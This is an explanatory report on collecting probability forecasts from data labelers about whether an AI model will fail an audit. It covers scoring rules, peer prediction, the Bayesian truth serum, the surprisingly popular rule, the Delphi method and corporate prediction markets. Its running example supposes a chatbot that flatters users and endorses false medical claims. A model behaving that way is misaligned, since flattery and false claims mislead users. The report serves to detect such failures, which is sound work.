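The simplest way to collect a probability is to ask for a number from 0 to 100. Some researchers instead present a list of yes-or-no questions, asking whether the chance is above 10%, above 20% and so on. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reports that in a study by Atanasov and colleagues, these lists took people twice as long as alternatives such as text boxes, and more people dropped out.

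Forecasts also take paid working time. Yagudin and colleagues imagined 20 employees, each paid $50 to $500 an hour, spending one to four hours on a single prediction market, for a total of $1,000 to $40,000. A survey question should be much quicker. If 100 labelers earn $40 an hour and each spends 15 minutes on it, including time to review some of the model's answers, the question costs $1,000.

Labelers should give their probabilities before they discuss the model or see anyone else's answer. *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015) explains that an average can be more accurate than the individual estimates because errors cancel when the estimates fall evenly on both sides of the truth. They don't cancel if everyone guesses too high or everyone guesses too low. The study tested this only on people's first answers, because later answers were no longer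 independent. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, an experiment with more than 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions, found that seeing other people's answers sometimes led to herding and made the crowd less accurate.

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites a political forecasting tournament in which combining independent forecasts substantially improved accuracy. A team leader who calls the new version "our best yet" before the survey could spoil that benefit by pushing all the labelers' estimates in the same direction.

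### The quadratic scoring rule

Once the audit is finished, the company can score each forecast. It should use a proper scoring rule, under which people expect the best score by reporting what they believe. The best known is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. As a payment, it can take this form:

payment = 1 − (p − outcome)²

Here *p* is the reported probability, and the outcome is 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters often report only the squared part, where a lower score is better.

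Consider a labeler who believes that the chance of failure is 30%. The table shows what she would earn for different reports.

| Reported probability | Payment if the model fails | Payment if it doesn't | Average she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

She does best by reporting 30%, and the same holds for any other belief. If her true belief is *q*, her average payment works out as:

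1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Her report affects only the last term, which costs her nothing if *p* equals *q* and something otherwise.

The squaring is needed to give honest reports the best expected score. If the company subtracted the unsquared distance between the forecast and the outcome from 1, the same labeler would expect 0.58 for an honest report of 30% and 0.70 for a report of 0%. Any labeler who thought the chance of failure was below 50% would expect the highest score from reporting 0%.

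Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, list two other well-known rules that reward honesty, the spherical and the logarithmic. The logarithmic rule is awkward for paying workers, because a labeler who reports 0% for an event that then happens would owe an infinite amount. The company can choose the size of the bonus, because a rule still rewards honesty if it is multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added.

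#### How small the incentive is

The labeler who believes 30% but reports 10% loses only 0.04 on average, or 40 cents if the top payment is $10. She also earns more than an honest colleague whenever the model doesn't fail, which she expects 70% of the time. The honest forecaster would need about 80 independent questions like this one to expect a lead of two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

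Scoring rules also rely on people caring only about their average payment. A cautious labeler may prefer to report 50%, which guarantees a score of 0.75. The company can reduce this problem by offering a fixed prize and letting the score set the chance of winning it, so that a score of 0.91 gives a 91% chance. A higher average score then always means a better chance of the prize, so caution no longer gives the labeler a reason to report 50%.

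Fear of losing work is harder to offset. With a top payment of $100, a labeler who believes the chance of failure is 30% expects to earn $4 more by reporting 30% than by reporting 10%. Suppose she thinks the higher forecast makes her more likely to lose a project worth $2,000 to her. An added risk of 0.2 percentage points would cancel the $4. If the added risk were five points, the company would need a top payment of $2,500 to make up for it. Convincing labelers that they won't lose work over an unwelcome forecast is therefore better than offering a larger bonus.

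A labeler may also doubt that she will receive the bonus. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who forecasts whether her firm will go bankrupt but gets paid only if it survives. She should report a zero chance of bankruptcy, because her accuracy affects her pay only if the firm survives. Labelers would have a similar reason to report no risk if withdrawing the model would end their project and their bonuses. The company could avoid this by setting the money aside in advance and paying it even to labelers who have left.

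Auditing every forecast would be expensive, but Lehmann points out that proper scoring still works when each forecast has only some chance of being scored. A company could ask about ten faults and audit two, but it would have to choose the two at random. If it audited only the faults that users complained about, labelers would have a reason to forecast what happens when users complain rather than what happens in general.

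#### Whether payment improves forecasts

Even a weak incentive may be useful if it leads people to look harder. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which people guessed which of two boxes of marbles the researchers had chosen. They could draw a marble as evidence, but only after doing an extra task without pay. People who earned money for a correct guess did the most extra tasks, and those on a flat fee did the fewest. People who did more of these tasks were also more accurate.

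Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to different payment schemes for ten forecasting tasks. Participants who were scored against the truth were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the forecasts of proven experts. The latter group was clearly more accurate than participants who received no reward for accuracy. A bonus should therefore help most when labelers have something to check, such as a sample of the new version's answers.

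### Failures that nobody can check in time

Some outcomes are known too late to score labelers' answers, or are never known. A company might want to know whether its chatbot will make lonely users more isolated over five years, but few labelers will wait that long for a bonus. If possible, the company should ask about something it can check sooner, such as how often an audit after two months will find the model discouraging users from seeing friends. When no such outcome exists, it can pay labelers based on how their answers compare with each other's.

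The simplest way to compare labelers' answers is to pay people when their answers match, but this discourages them from sharing what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of two people labeling a photograph of an Iberian lynx. If one recognizes the species but doubts that the other will, she has a better chance of being paid for writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx". A labeler who had noticed an unusual fault would have the same reason not to report it.

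A gentler version scores each forecast against the average or median of a group. Karger and colleagues succeeded with this approach, but their participants were predicting the answers of proven forecasters, whom they may have trusted to be close to the truth. Labelers predicting other labelers might behave differently. Court and colleagues used a group median to reward people's forecasts of box office revenue in Australia. According to Lehmann, these forecasts beat random guessing but were much less accurate than the same people's answers to other questions that the researchers scored against the truth. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

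#### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues designed peer prediction to remove the advantage of giving the popular answer. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. People have a good experience with a good product 85% of the time and with a bad one 45% of the time, so 65% of all experiences are good.

Suppose a labeler has a bad experience with a chatbot. The chatbot is now more likely to be bad, but the next labeler still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the company paid for matching answers, she would therefore report a good experience. Under peer prediction, the company instead uses her report to forecast another labeler's report. It puts the chance of a good report at 54% if she reports a bad experience and 71% if she reports a good one. The company then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule, so she doesn't need to do any calculations. With the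 quadratic rule, her expected score is 0.75 if she is honest and 0.72 if she isn't.

The method relies on strong assumptions. The company must know how likely the product is to be good and how often products of each quality lead to each kind of experience, and the labelers must share those beliefs. Given the product's quality, the labelers' experiences must be independent of one another. The labelers must care only about their average payment, and each must expect the others to be honest.

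If labelers expect the others to lie, honesty may no longer earn them the most. In the same example, honest labelers earn about 0.78 on average. If they all report "good" regardless of what they saw, each earns 0.92, and anyone who reports something else earns less. This would especially attract labelers who think that good news also pleases the client. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proof that in the simplest case, where two people report on a single yes-or-no question with no other information, they can always earn more by coordinating on useless answers than by being honest.

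In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested what people do in practice by having more than 3,000 American online workers play a game about children collecting Halloween candy. The children visit one of two types of house, which give out two kinds of candy in different proportions. Each player secretly received a candy and reported its kind to a clown, who paid players according to how their claims compared. Under one payment rule, honest players would earn an average of $0.91, while players who all claimed the same candy would earn $1.20 or $1.50. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk but could see a summary of past claims.

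When useless answers paid more, most players learned to coordinate on them. After the researchers changed the rules so that identical claims no longer paid best, players stopped making them but still didn't become honest. Most people who played without peer prediction told the truth consistently.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) objects that the players needed almost no effort to learn the truth, and that nobody told them honesty could be a winning strategy. A labeler who has to reread 50 answers to form an opinion may need a stronger incentive than a player who only has to report which candy they saw.

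Newer versions compare people's answers over many tasks. Some pay people only for how much more they agree on a shared task than across unrelated tasks, so people who always give the same answer earn nothing. This suits ratings, since labelers judge hundreds of items, but it is less suitable for forecasts of a release because there is usually only one release to ask about.

#### The Bayesian truth serum

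Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum doesn't require the company to know what labelers believed beforehand. Each person answers a question and estimates what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted:

score = log (actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of labelers expect the model to fail the audit, but on average labelers guess that only 15% will say so. Using natural logarithms, "failure" scores about 0.7. "No failure" scores about −0.2, because 70% chose it when labelers expected 85% to.

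Honest answers can earn a better score because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A labeler who has seen the model flatter people might guess that 22% of her colleagues expect a failure, while those who haven't seen it guess 12%. She realizes that their lower guesses will pull the average below her own, so she expects "failure" to be more common than the average guess. Colleagues who expect no failure have the same reason to think their own answer will be more common than the average guess.

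Weaver and Prelec (2013) acknowledge in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in real data. The theory assumes that people begin with the same beliefs, and that those who give the same answer make the same guess about everyone else's answers. It also assumes that the group is large and that each person expects the others to be honest.

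An experiment with 133 people nevertheless produced encouraging results. Participants said which of 72 names and terms they recognized, without knowing that 24 were invented. In some groups, the third with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each, while in others a random third did. Some participants in each condition also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognize. Participants scored with the truth serum claimed to recognize fewer invented items than the ordinary control group, even when they earned money for exaggerating, and they recognized about as many real ones.

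Lehmann doubts that the formula caused the effect. The researchers told participants that honesty would raise their scores but didn't explain how, so the promise alone may have caused it. In another of their experiments, participants saw their scores without being promised this, and claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. This is some evidence that the formula itself works.

A company should be careful about making the same promise, because honesty brings the best score only if the assumptions hold and others are honest too, which nobody can guarantee. Labelers who found this out might distrust every later survey. Warning labelers that people tend to exaggerate may be a simpler alternative. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 81% of students said they would vote to donate to a public good when the vote was hypothetical, but only 40% did when it was real. Promising students that honesty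 would pay reduced the 81% to 66%, and warning them about exaggeration worked just as well.

The test closest to labeling is probably one by Timko and colleagues, who used a related method with online clickworkers. According to Lehmann, the method slightly but significantly improved the information the clickworkers gave about themselves.

#### The surprisingly popular answer

A company can also use the same two questions to choose an answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. If 30% of labelers expect a failure, but labelers predict on average that only 15% will, the method chooses "failure" even though 70% disagree.

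They illustrate the idea by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know many others will get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia weren't the capital, and 90% if it were. People who know these figures but aren't sure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict a share between them. The actual share is 60%, so the correct answer, "no", is more popular than predicted.

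Across 490 questions about general knowledge, skin lesions and the price of art, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art results may be the most relevant to forecasting rare failures. People know that few paintings sell for more than $30,000, so most guess low when they are unsure. When a painting was worth $100,000, an individual art professional had about a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time. Labelers who know that most releases go well could outvote a correct minority in the same way.

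None of these questions concerned the future. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) used the rule to predict outcomes in American football, elections and basketball. They compared its predictions with those of FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

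| Forecasters and events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 216 football games | 54% | 51% | 62% |
| Students with the best quiz scores, same games | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| Online workers, 110 election races | 79% | 80% | 86% |
| Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, same races | 77% | 72% | 86% |
| Workers with the best quiz scores, same races | 80% | 83% | 86% |
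| Mostly basketball and betting fans, 465 basketball games | 66% | 67% | 68% |

The gains were small enough to be due to chance, and they appeared mainly among people who had shown they knew the subject. People's own opinion of their expertise was a poor guide. A company that tried the rule should therefore test labelers' knowledge, perhaps by asking them what the last audit found.

Rare failures create two further difficulties. First, if such failures follow only 10% of releases, even a labeler who thinks the new version has a 40% chance of failing will answer no when asked whether she expects a failure. The company could instead ask whether this version is more likely to fail than the last one. Second, the rule can raise an alarm because of a single labeler. If three labelers in a hundred expect a failure, and the labelers guessed on average that two would, "failure" is surprisingly popular.

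Researchers have extended the surprisingly popular rule to rankings, which could help a company decide which faults to investigate first. Five faults can be ranked in 120 ways, too many for labelers to predict how often others will give each ranking. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes a method that needs much less information from labelers and still outperformed ordinary voting rules.

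#### Errors that labelers share

All these methods compare labelers with one another, so they can't expose a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Suppose labelers have learned from the company's guidelines to treat warm praise as good service. They may all honestly report that a flattering model is fine and all earn good scores under peer prediction. The surprisingly popular rule can select a minority answer only if some labelers have the right evidence. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

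Labelers may also be able to manipulate these methods. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a labeler who wants the company to delay a release could answer "failure" and then predict that almost nobody else will. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying labelers with the Bayesian truth serum, but that would reintroduce that method's problems.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for paying people when nobody can check their answers, and concluded that businesses should not adopt them yet. Most are so complicated that people can't see how their answers affect their pay. Research continues, and in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models instead of people. For now, a company that wants labelers' views on a distant outcome would probably do better to pay a flat fee. It could still ask labelers to guess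 each other's answers, and question the dissenters if the actual answers differ from those guesses.

### Training, discussion and feedback

Yagudin and colleagues point out that most people are unfamiliar with probabilities. A labeler might write 50% to mean "I don't know", or 90% to mean "I'm quite worried". Training should teach her to start from the base rate of failure and adjust it. If the base rate is 10% and she notices a sign that is three times as common before failures as before successes, she should raise her estimate to 25%.

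Good evidence shows that brief training of this kind helps in other fields. In a large tournament on world politics run by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, volunteers who took less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6–11% better than untrained volunteers. Yagudin and colleagues think finding talented forecasters helped even more. But Good Judgment, a company that employs such forecasters, first wants to see forecasts on at least 100 questions and then a three-month trial. Many labelers will have moved to another project by then, so training is more practical.

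After labelers forecast privately, the company could let them learn from each other with the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A coordinator collects anonymous forecasts and reasons, sends everyone a summary, and asks for revised forecasts, so people can react to an argument without knowing whether it came from a newcomer or a manager. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of separate judgments in 12 of 16 comparisons.

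The reasons in the summary are at least as important as the numbers. Suppose the median forecast is 10%, but one labeler says 60% because the model endorsed three false medical claims in a single afternoon. If the summary gives only the numbers, she may move toward 10%, even though the others might have moved toward 60% had they seen the three answers. The company should keep the original forecasts to check later whether the discussion helped. One extra round is probably enough, since each round takes paid time and some labelers will drop out.

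Once the audit is complete, labelers should see the result alongside their forecasts. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback every day, which may be one reason their probabilities of rain are often well calibrated. A labeler learns much less from a single result. If she said 30% and the model failed, she wasn't necessarily wrong, and if the company treats her as though she were, she may say 90% next time. Showing her all her past estimates, grouped by the probability she gave, would help more. If she has said "about 30%" twenty times in the weekly audit exercises and the event happened twelve times, she can see that she tends to underestimate the risk.

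## Running a prediction market among workers

A company could let labelers bet on the result of the audit instead of asking them for probabilities and scoring them later. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Siemens, Hewlett-Packard, Google, Ford and Microsoft have all tried this with their staff. The forecasts were usually good, but few companies kept their markets going. None is known to have let labelers bet on whether an AI model would fail.

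### How the market works

Suppose the company issues two contracts. "Failure" pays one unit of play money if the new version fails the flattery audit, and "no failure" pays one unit if it passes. "Failure" currently costs 0.10. A labeler who thinks the chance of failure is 30% expects a "failure" contract to pay 0.30 on average, so she buys some. Her purchases raise the price until it reaches 0.30, when she stops because another contract would cost as much as she expects to get back. The price then implies a 30% chance of failure until somebody disagrees enough to trade.

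On an ordinary exchange, she could buy only if somebody else wanted to sell. Among 100 labelers, there may be nobody to trade with for days. The economist Robin Hanson devised an automated market maker to solve this problem. It is a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its prices after each purchase, using this formula:

price of "failure" = e^(F/b) / (e^(F/b) + e^(N/b))

*F* and *N* are the numbers of "failure" and "no failure" contracts the program has sold, and *e* is about 2.718. The company chooses *b*, the liquidity parameter, which controls how much each purchase moves the price. The prices of the two contracts always add up to one. If *b* is 100 and the company wants "failure" to start at 10%, the base rate in this example, it starts the program with *N* 220 higher than *F*, as if those contracts had already been sold.

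To move the price from 10% to 30%, a labeler has to buy about 135 contracts. The first costs about 0.10 and the last about 0.30. The total is:

cost = b × ln[(1 − old price) / (1 − new price)] = 100 × ln(0.9 / 0.7) ≈ 25

If the model fails the audit, she receives 135 units, a profit of 110. If it passes, she loses the 25 she staked. If the true chance of failure is 30%, she gains about 15 units on average.

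In effect, the program pays each trader for how much she improves the forecast under the logarithmic scoring rule. That rule is awkward in a survey because it allows unlimited losses, but a trader pays in advance and can't lose more than she spends.

The company covers the program's losses. It loses the most, 100 × ln 10 or about 230 units, if the model fails after traders have pushed the price close to 100%. If the model passes, the company loses at most about 11 units. The table shows how these amounts depend on *b*.

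| Liquidity parameter *b* | Contracts needed to move the price from 10% to 30% | Cost to the trader | Most the company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 23 |
| 100 | 135 | 25 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 251 | 2,303 |

If *b* is too small, a single labeler's impulsive bet can move the price sharply, and if it is too large, labelers with modest budgets can hardly move the price at all.

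When failures are rare, small budgets could also let a few nervous traders raise a false alarm. Suppose *b* is 100 and every labeler has 20 units. One worried labeler can raise the price from 10% to 26%. Labelers who think 10% was right have to buy "no failure", which costs about 0.83 per contract on average, so it would take five of them to bring the price back down.

An unreasonable starting price lets the first trader make easy money, as Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) point out in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. If the company started "failure" at 50% when the base rate was 10%, the winner might be whoever traded first. With few traders, the price might also stay too close to where it started.

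### Google, Ford and Koch Industries

Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. They compared the markets' forecasts with estimates by the companies' own experts, using mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and result.

| Markets | Who could trade | Squared error compared with experts | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2005–2007 | All employees, some contractors and vendors | 27% lower (demand for products) | Optimism, which faded |
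| Ford car sales, 2010 | Staff with relevant expertise | 25% lower | Overreaction to news, which faded |
| Ford car features, 2010 | Staff with relevant expertise | No expert forecast | Strong optimism |
| Koch, 2008–2013 | 58 invited employees | 8–9% lower | Almost none |

The comparison at Ford is the most demanding, because the company relied on its experts' weekly sales forecasts to plan production. The market's squared error was 25% lower than the experts', so its typical miss was about 14% smaller. With only 78 forecasts, however, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). The most accurate combination of the two forecasts weighted the market at about two thirds and the expert at about one third, so the expert's forecast was still useful. At Google and Koch, the "expert forecasts" were only the ranges and thresholds that knowledgeable employees chose when setting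 up the questions, perhaps without much effort.

#### Optimism at Google

Google's markets are especially relevant because some contractors and vendors could take part. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) reported that 1,463 of the 6,425 people with accounts made at least one trade. They traded with a play currency called Goobles, which Google converted each quarter into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Because a raffle gives every extra Gooble the same value, traders have less reason to gamble on long shots than they would if a single prize went to the richest trader.

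Many questions were about whether Google would meet its quarterly goals, such as finishing a product on time or reaching a certain sound quality in its Google Talk service. About 30% were "fun" questions on subjects like the new Star Wars film. Trading in the fun and serious markets tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that the fun markets didn't draw people away from the serious ones.

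Traders were too optimistic. In markets with two outcomes, the one that was better for Google traded at an average of 46% but happened only about 20% of the time. These averages give more weight to heavily traded markets. A manager who read the prices as probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk of the worse outcome.

The optimism was strongest for questions about finishing projects on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found a smaller bias, which was not statistically significant, in the 22 markets on product quality, the ones more like a question about a chatbot's faults. That is encouraging, but 22 markets are too few to rule out a substantial bias. Across all the markets, the optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years.

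Moods affected prices too. After a day on which Google's shares rose 2%, the optimistic bias was about 4 percentage points larger. Traders also seem to have influenced their neighbors. Cowgill and colleagues found that employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar bets, but only after they began sitting close together. Labelers often work from home, but a busy group chat could make their bets less independent in the same way.

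#### Which traders were accurate

Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades in Google's prediction market. They tended to be too optimistic about their own projects, perhaps because they wanted to impress management or sincerely overestimated their teams. They did not profit from their inside knowledge. New employees, most of them straight from university, were also too optimistic.

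Traders with more experience did better, as did those who had made money before. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also found that programmers and employees at the two largest offices tended to bet against the biases and earn more. In the 2008 analysis, programmers leaned optimistic, so the evidence about them is less clear. Traders who did badly tended to stop trading, which probably helped the market improve.

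For an AI company, this suggests including people who know the model but have no stake in its success. Labelers may fit that description better than the engineers who built the model. But the Google market improved as people traded over several quarters, whereas many labelers move to another project within weeks.

#### Predicting other people's reactions

Ford ran a prediction market in which employees forecast which proposed car features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would attract enough interest from focus groups. This is similar to asking labelers how users will react to a model, because workers who know the product are predicting how outsiders will respond. The market did poorly. Features whose market prices implied less than about a 70% chance of success succeeded much less often than predicted, and those with mixed support among employees appear never to have attracted enough interest.

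The starting price of 50% doesn't fully explain the result, because the bias remained after dozens of trades. Employees may have liked the features and assumed that customers would too. The study covers only the first 15 days, and the market might have improved later. Even so, the failure is a reason to ask labelers to predict audit results rather than how much the public will like the model.

Koch's markets had almost no bias. The company invited 58 employees with relevant expertise, and 57 took part. The only prize was publicity for the most successful traders. Participants made an average of 220 trades each, mostly on outside matters such as unemployment or the price of spandex in China. They probably had less reason for wishful thinking about those than about their own company's products, so part of Koch's success may not carry over to markets about AI models.

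Two older trials were much smaller, with roughly 20 to 60 traders each. According to Yagudin and colleagues, a market at Siemens predicted that a software project would definitely miss its deadline, although the company's planning tools suggested it could be met. At Hewlett-Packard, a market forecast printer sales more accurately than the company's usual methods. A market therefore doesn't necessarily need a huge workforce.

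### Microsoft's markets on schedules and software quality

Microsoft provides the closest precedent for betting on the faults of an AI model, because its employees bet on software they were still building. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007), a set of slides from the company's Information Markets Group, lists about a dozen markets on project schedules, one on the number of bugs in a product and one on a quality metric.

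Berg described the schedule markets as "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The date range with the highest price was usually correct, and when it wasn't, the correct range was usually next to it. The accuracy of the other markets varied with how much traders knew and how many took part. Berg gave no separate results for the bug count or the quality metric, which would have been the most useful here. There was too little data for proper scoring, and often no other forecast to compare with, so even the praise for the schedule markets rests on the organizers' impressions.

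Schedules are probably easier to forecast than quality after release, because a programmer can see how much of her own work remains and the project's deadline depends on work like hers. A labeler sees only some of the model's answers, and the audit depends partly on what users ask. The bug count is a closer comparison, but it doesn't measure how much the bugs will bother anyone.

Some of the markets on project schedules undermined managers, and in one extreme case Microsoft closed a market early. Everybody could see the prices, so employees might learn that a project was likely to be late before its manager had a plan. Berg also noted that managers weren't interested in the forecast if a project was on time and were too busy for it if the project was late. An AI company preparing a launch could easily have the same problems. If the price of "failure" jumps two days before the release, managers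 will need an agreed response, or they may just resent the people who set up the market.

Microsoft's first system looked like a stock exchange and used Hanson's market maker. In 2006 the company replaced it with one that let people bet by moving a slider, because the old design had discouraged some of them. Berg recommended a sponsor senior enough to keep a market open when middle managers resisted it. Uncontroversial questions were easier to introduce but often attracted few traders, so Berg suggested starting with large introductory markets to build a pool of experienced traders before running smaller ones on critical subjects.

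### Why companies stopped using them

According to Berg, most groups at Microsoft found the markets an interesting experiment, but the early adopters did not make them part of their business. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended along with its collaboration with Caltech academics. Yagudin and colleagues say that Google's market ended after its main advocates left, although the company later started a new one.

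Cowgill and Zitzewitz nevertheless argue that company markets produce well-calibrated forecasts once traders have enough experience, and that the main question is whether managers will accept the consequences of sharing the information. They know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they couldn't name, became a well-known debacle.

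They suggest motives besides embarrassment. Managers may already know about the problem and not want to discourage staff, or they may prefer that nobody measure a project's quality until customers have seen it. A price that signals trouble at a listed company can also become inside information about its shares, so Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

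Yagudin and colleagues are more skeptical. They are much surer that companies abandon prediction markets than of why they do, and they advised the lending company that commissioned their report not to start one. They think academics have overstated the benefits, partly because researchers who lose interest in a subject seldom write down why. They also cite a review of laboratory markets that found prices reflected public information much better than private information. This is a serious concern because the point of asking labelers is to learn what only they have seen.

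Their other explanation is cost. They guess that the time employees spent on Google's markets was worth between $50,000 and $15 million in wages, most likely about $1.5 million. The prizes came to about $100,000 over the ten quarters. Managers will notice people trading at work, but may never notice if a market makes decisions slightly better.

Both sides have a stake in their conclusions. Cowgill helped create Google's markets as an employee and later received financial support and data from the company. Yagudin and colleagues sell forecasting services that compete with internal markets. The two positions are compatible, because an accurate market may not be worth having if nobody acts on its forecasts, and companies can abandon a market because its forecasts were accurate.

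Managers occasionally acted on a market's forecast. For six quarters, Google missed its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project, and traders bet heavily against it. A senior executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", to laughter, and described changes to the plan. Google made the hire that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which goals would have a market, to test whether markets changed outcomes more generally, but even Google had too few goals for such a test.

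### What would change with contract labelers

An AI company could invite more labelers than Siemens or Hewlett-Packard had traders, but many might never trade. If labelers took part at the same rate as Google's account holders, about 23 of every 100 would trade. Google's employees could trade during a pause in their work, whereas labelers paid by the task would lose income unless the company paid them for their time. The automated market maker lets a small group trade, but the prices won't reflect what the labelers who don't trade know.

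Confidentiality is harder to maintain in a market than in a survey. To bet sensibly, labelers would need some idea of which version is due for release and when. Every trader, including people who also label for competitors, could then see from the price how risky the others thought that version was. Google left some projects out of its markets because too many employees would have learned about them. With a survey, the company can ask about "the model you rated this week" and keep the pooled answer to itself.

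Most labelers would be unfamiliar with how trading works, though software could hide much of the difficulty by asking for a probability and a maximum stake, then buying the right contracts automatically. Labelers would still need to understand that they can profit from a 30% forecast even if they don't expect a failure. Google's traders were more likely than other employees to have quantitative backgrounds or to subscribe to email lists about investing or poker. A pharmacist who has noticed wrong doses may have no such interests, and the market would lose her knowledge if she found trading confusing or distasteful.

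Labelers could also profit from failures they helped cause. Berg worried that one employee could delay a project to win a bet. A single labeler usually has little influence over a model trained on many people's work, but she might find a dangerous fault, buy "failure" contracts and not report the fault until after the release. The company could limit how many contracts each person holds and pay more for a report than the bet could earn. If each unit were worth ten cents, the 135 contracts in the example would pay $13.50, so a $50 reward for reporting a serious fault would be worth more.

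Scored surveys create a similar temptation, but the maximum payment limits it. In a market with no limit on holdings, a labeler who is certain of a failure can keep buying until she runs out of money.

Someone might also push the price down to make a model look safe. In the example, moving it from 30% back to 10% costs about 110 units, which the buyer gets back with a profit of 25 if the model passes. A team leader whose project depends on the release might willingly spend play money this way. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite research by Hanson and Ryan Oprea arguing that manipulation attracts informed traders, who can profit by correcting the price. The correction happens only if such traders exist and can join, which is doubtful when the company has restricted the market to a few dozen labelers.

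The market may also fail to reward labelers whose warnings prevent failures. Suppose a labeler notices a fault and raises the price of "failure" to 60%. In response, the company repairs the model before releasing it. The original question is now void, so the company returns everyone's stakes, and the labeler earns nothing for a useful warning. Yagudin and colleagues point out that traders dislike questions that may never resolve. To keep labelers interested, the company could pay a bonus to those whose trades led it to find a real fault.

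Engineers also couldn't tell from the price what that fault was. A rise from 10% to 40% could come from workers who had seen flattery in answers about medicine, workers who had heard a rumor, or one confident trader. The company would still have to ask traders for their reasons, and those who feared reprisal might not want to identify themselves.

Given these problems, a private survey is a better first step. A market's one clear advantage is that a labeler who discovers something after the survey closes can change the forecast that day. A company that wanted this could survey labelers first, start the market at the pooled forecast and keep it open until the day before the release. The weekly audit exercises could also serve as practice markets.

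### Bets on public markets

People with inside knowledge of AI companies can also bet real money on public sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and The Information reported that four of the accounts had together made over $13,000. The accounts may have belonged to insiders or to lucky outsiders.

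In early 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had fired an employee for using its confidential information in connection with prediction markets. The company did not name the employee or describe the bets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The same report, as excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, cited an analysis by the financial data platform Unusual Whales that flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on events involving OpenAI since March 2023. The analysis relied on signs such as account age and bet size, which can't prove who placed the bets.

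In the largest known case at a technology company, US prosecutors charged Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo in May 2026 with using unpublished data on the year's most popular searches to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (Fortune, 2026). In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

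US law can apply to such bets even when no shares are involved. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that to prove insider trading, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these markets, must show that a person intentionally traded on important nonpublic information, or passed it on, in breach of a duty of confidence to its source. A labeler who has signed a confidentiality agreement and bets on the release date of the model she is rating could plausibly meet those conditions. A bet in her employer's own market is different if the AI company has invited her to use what she knows.

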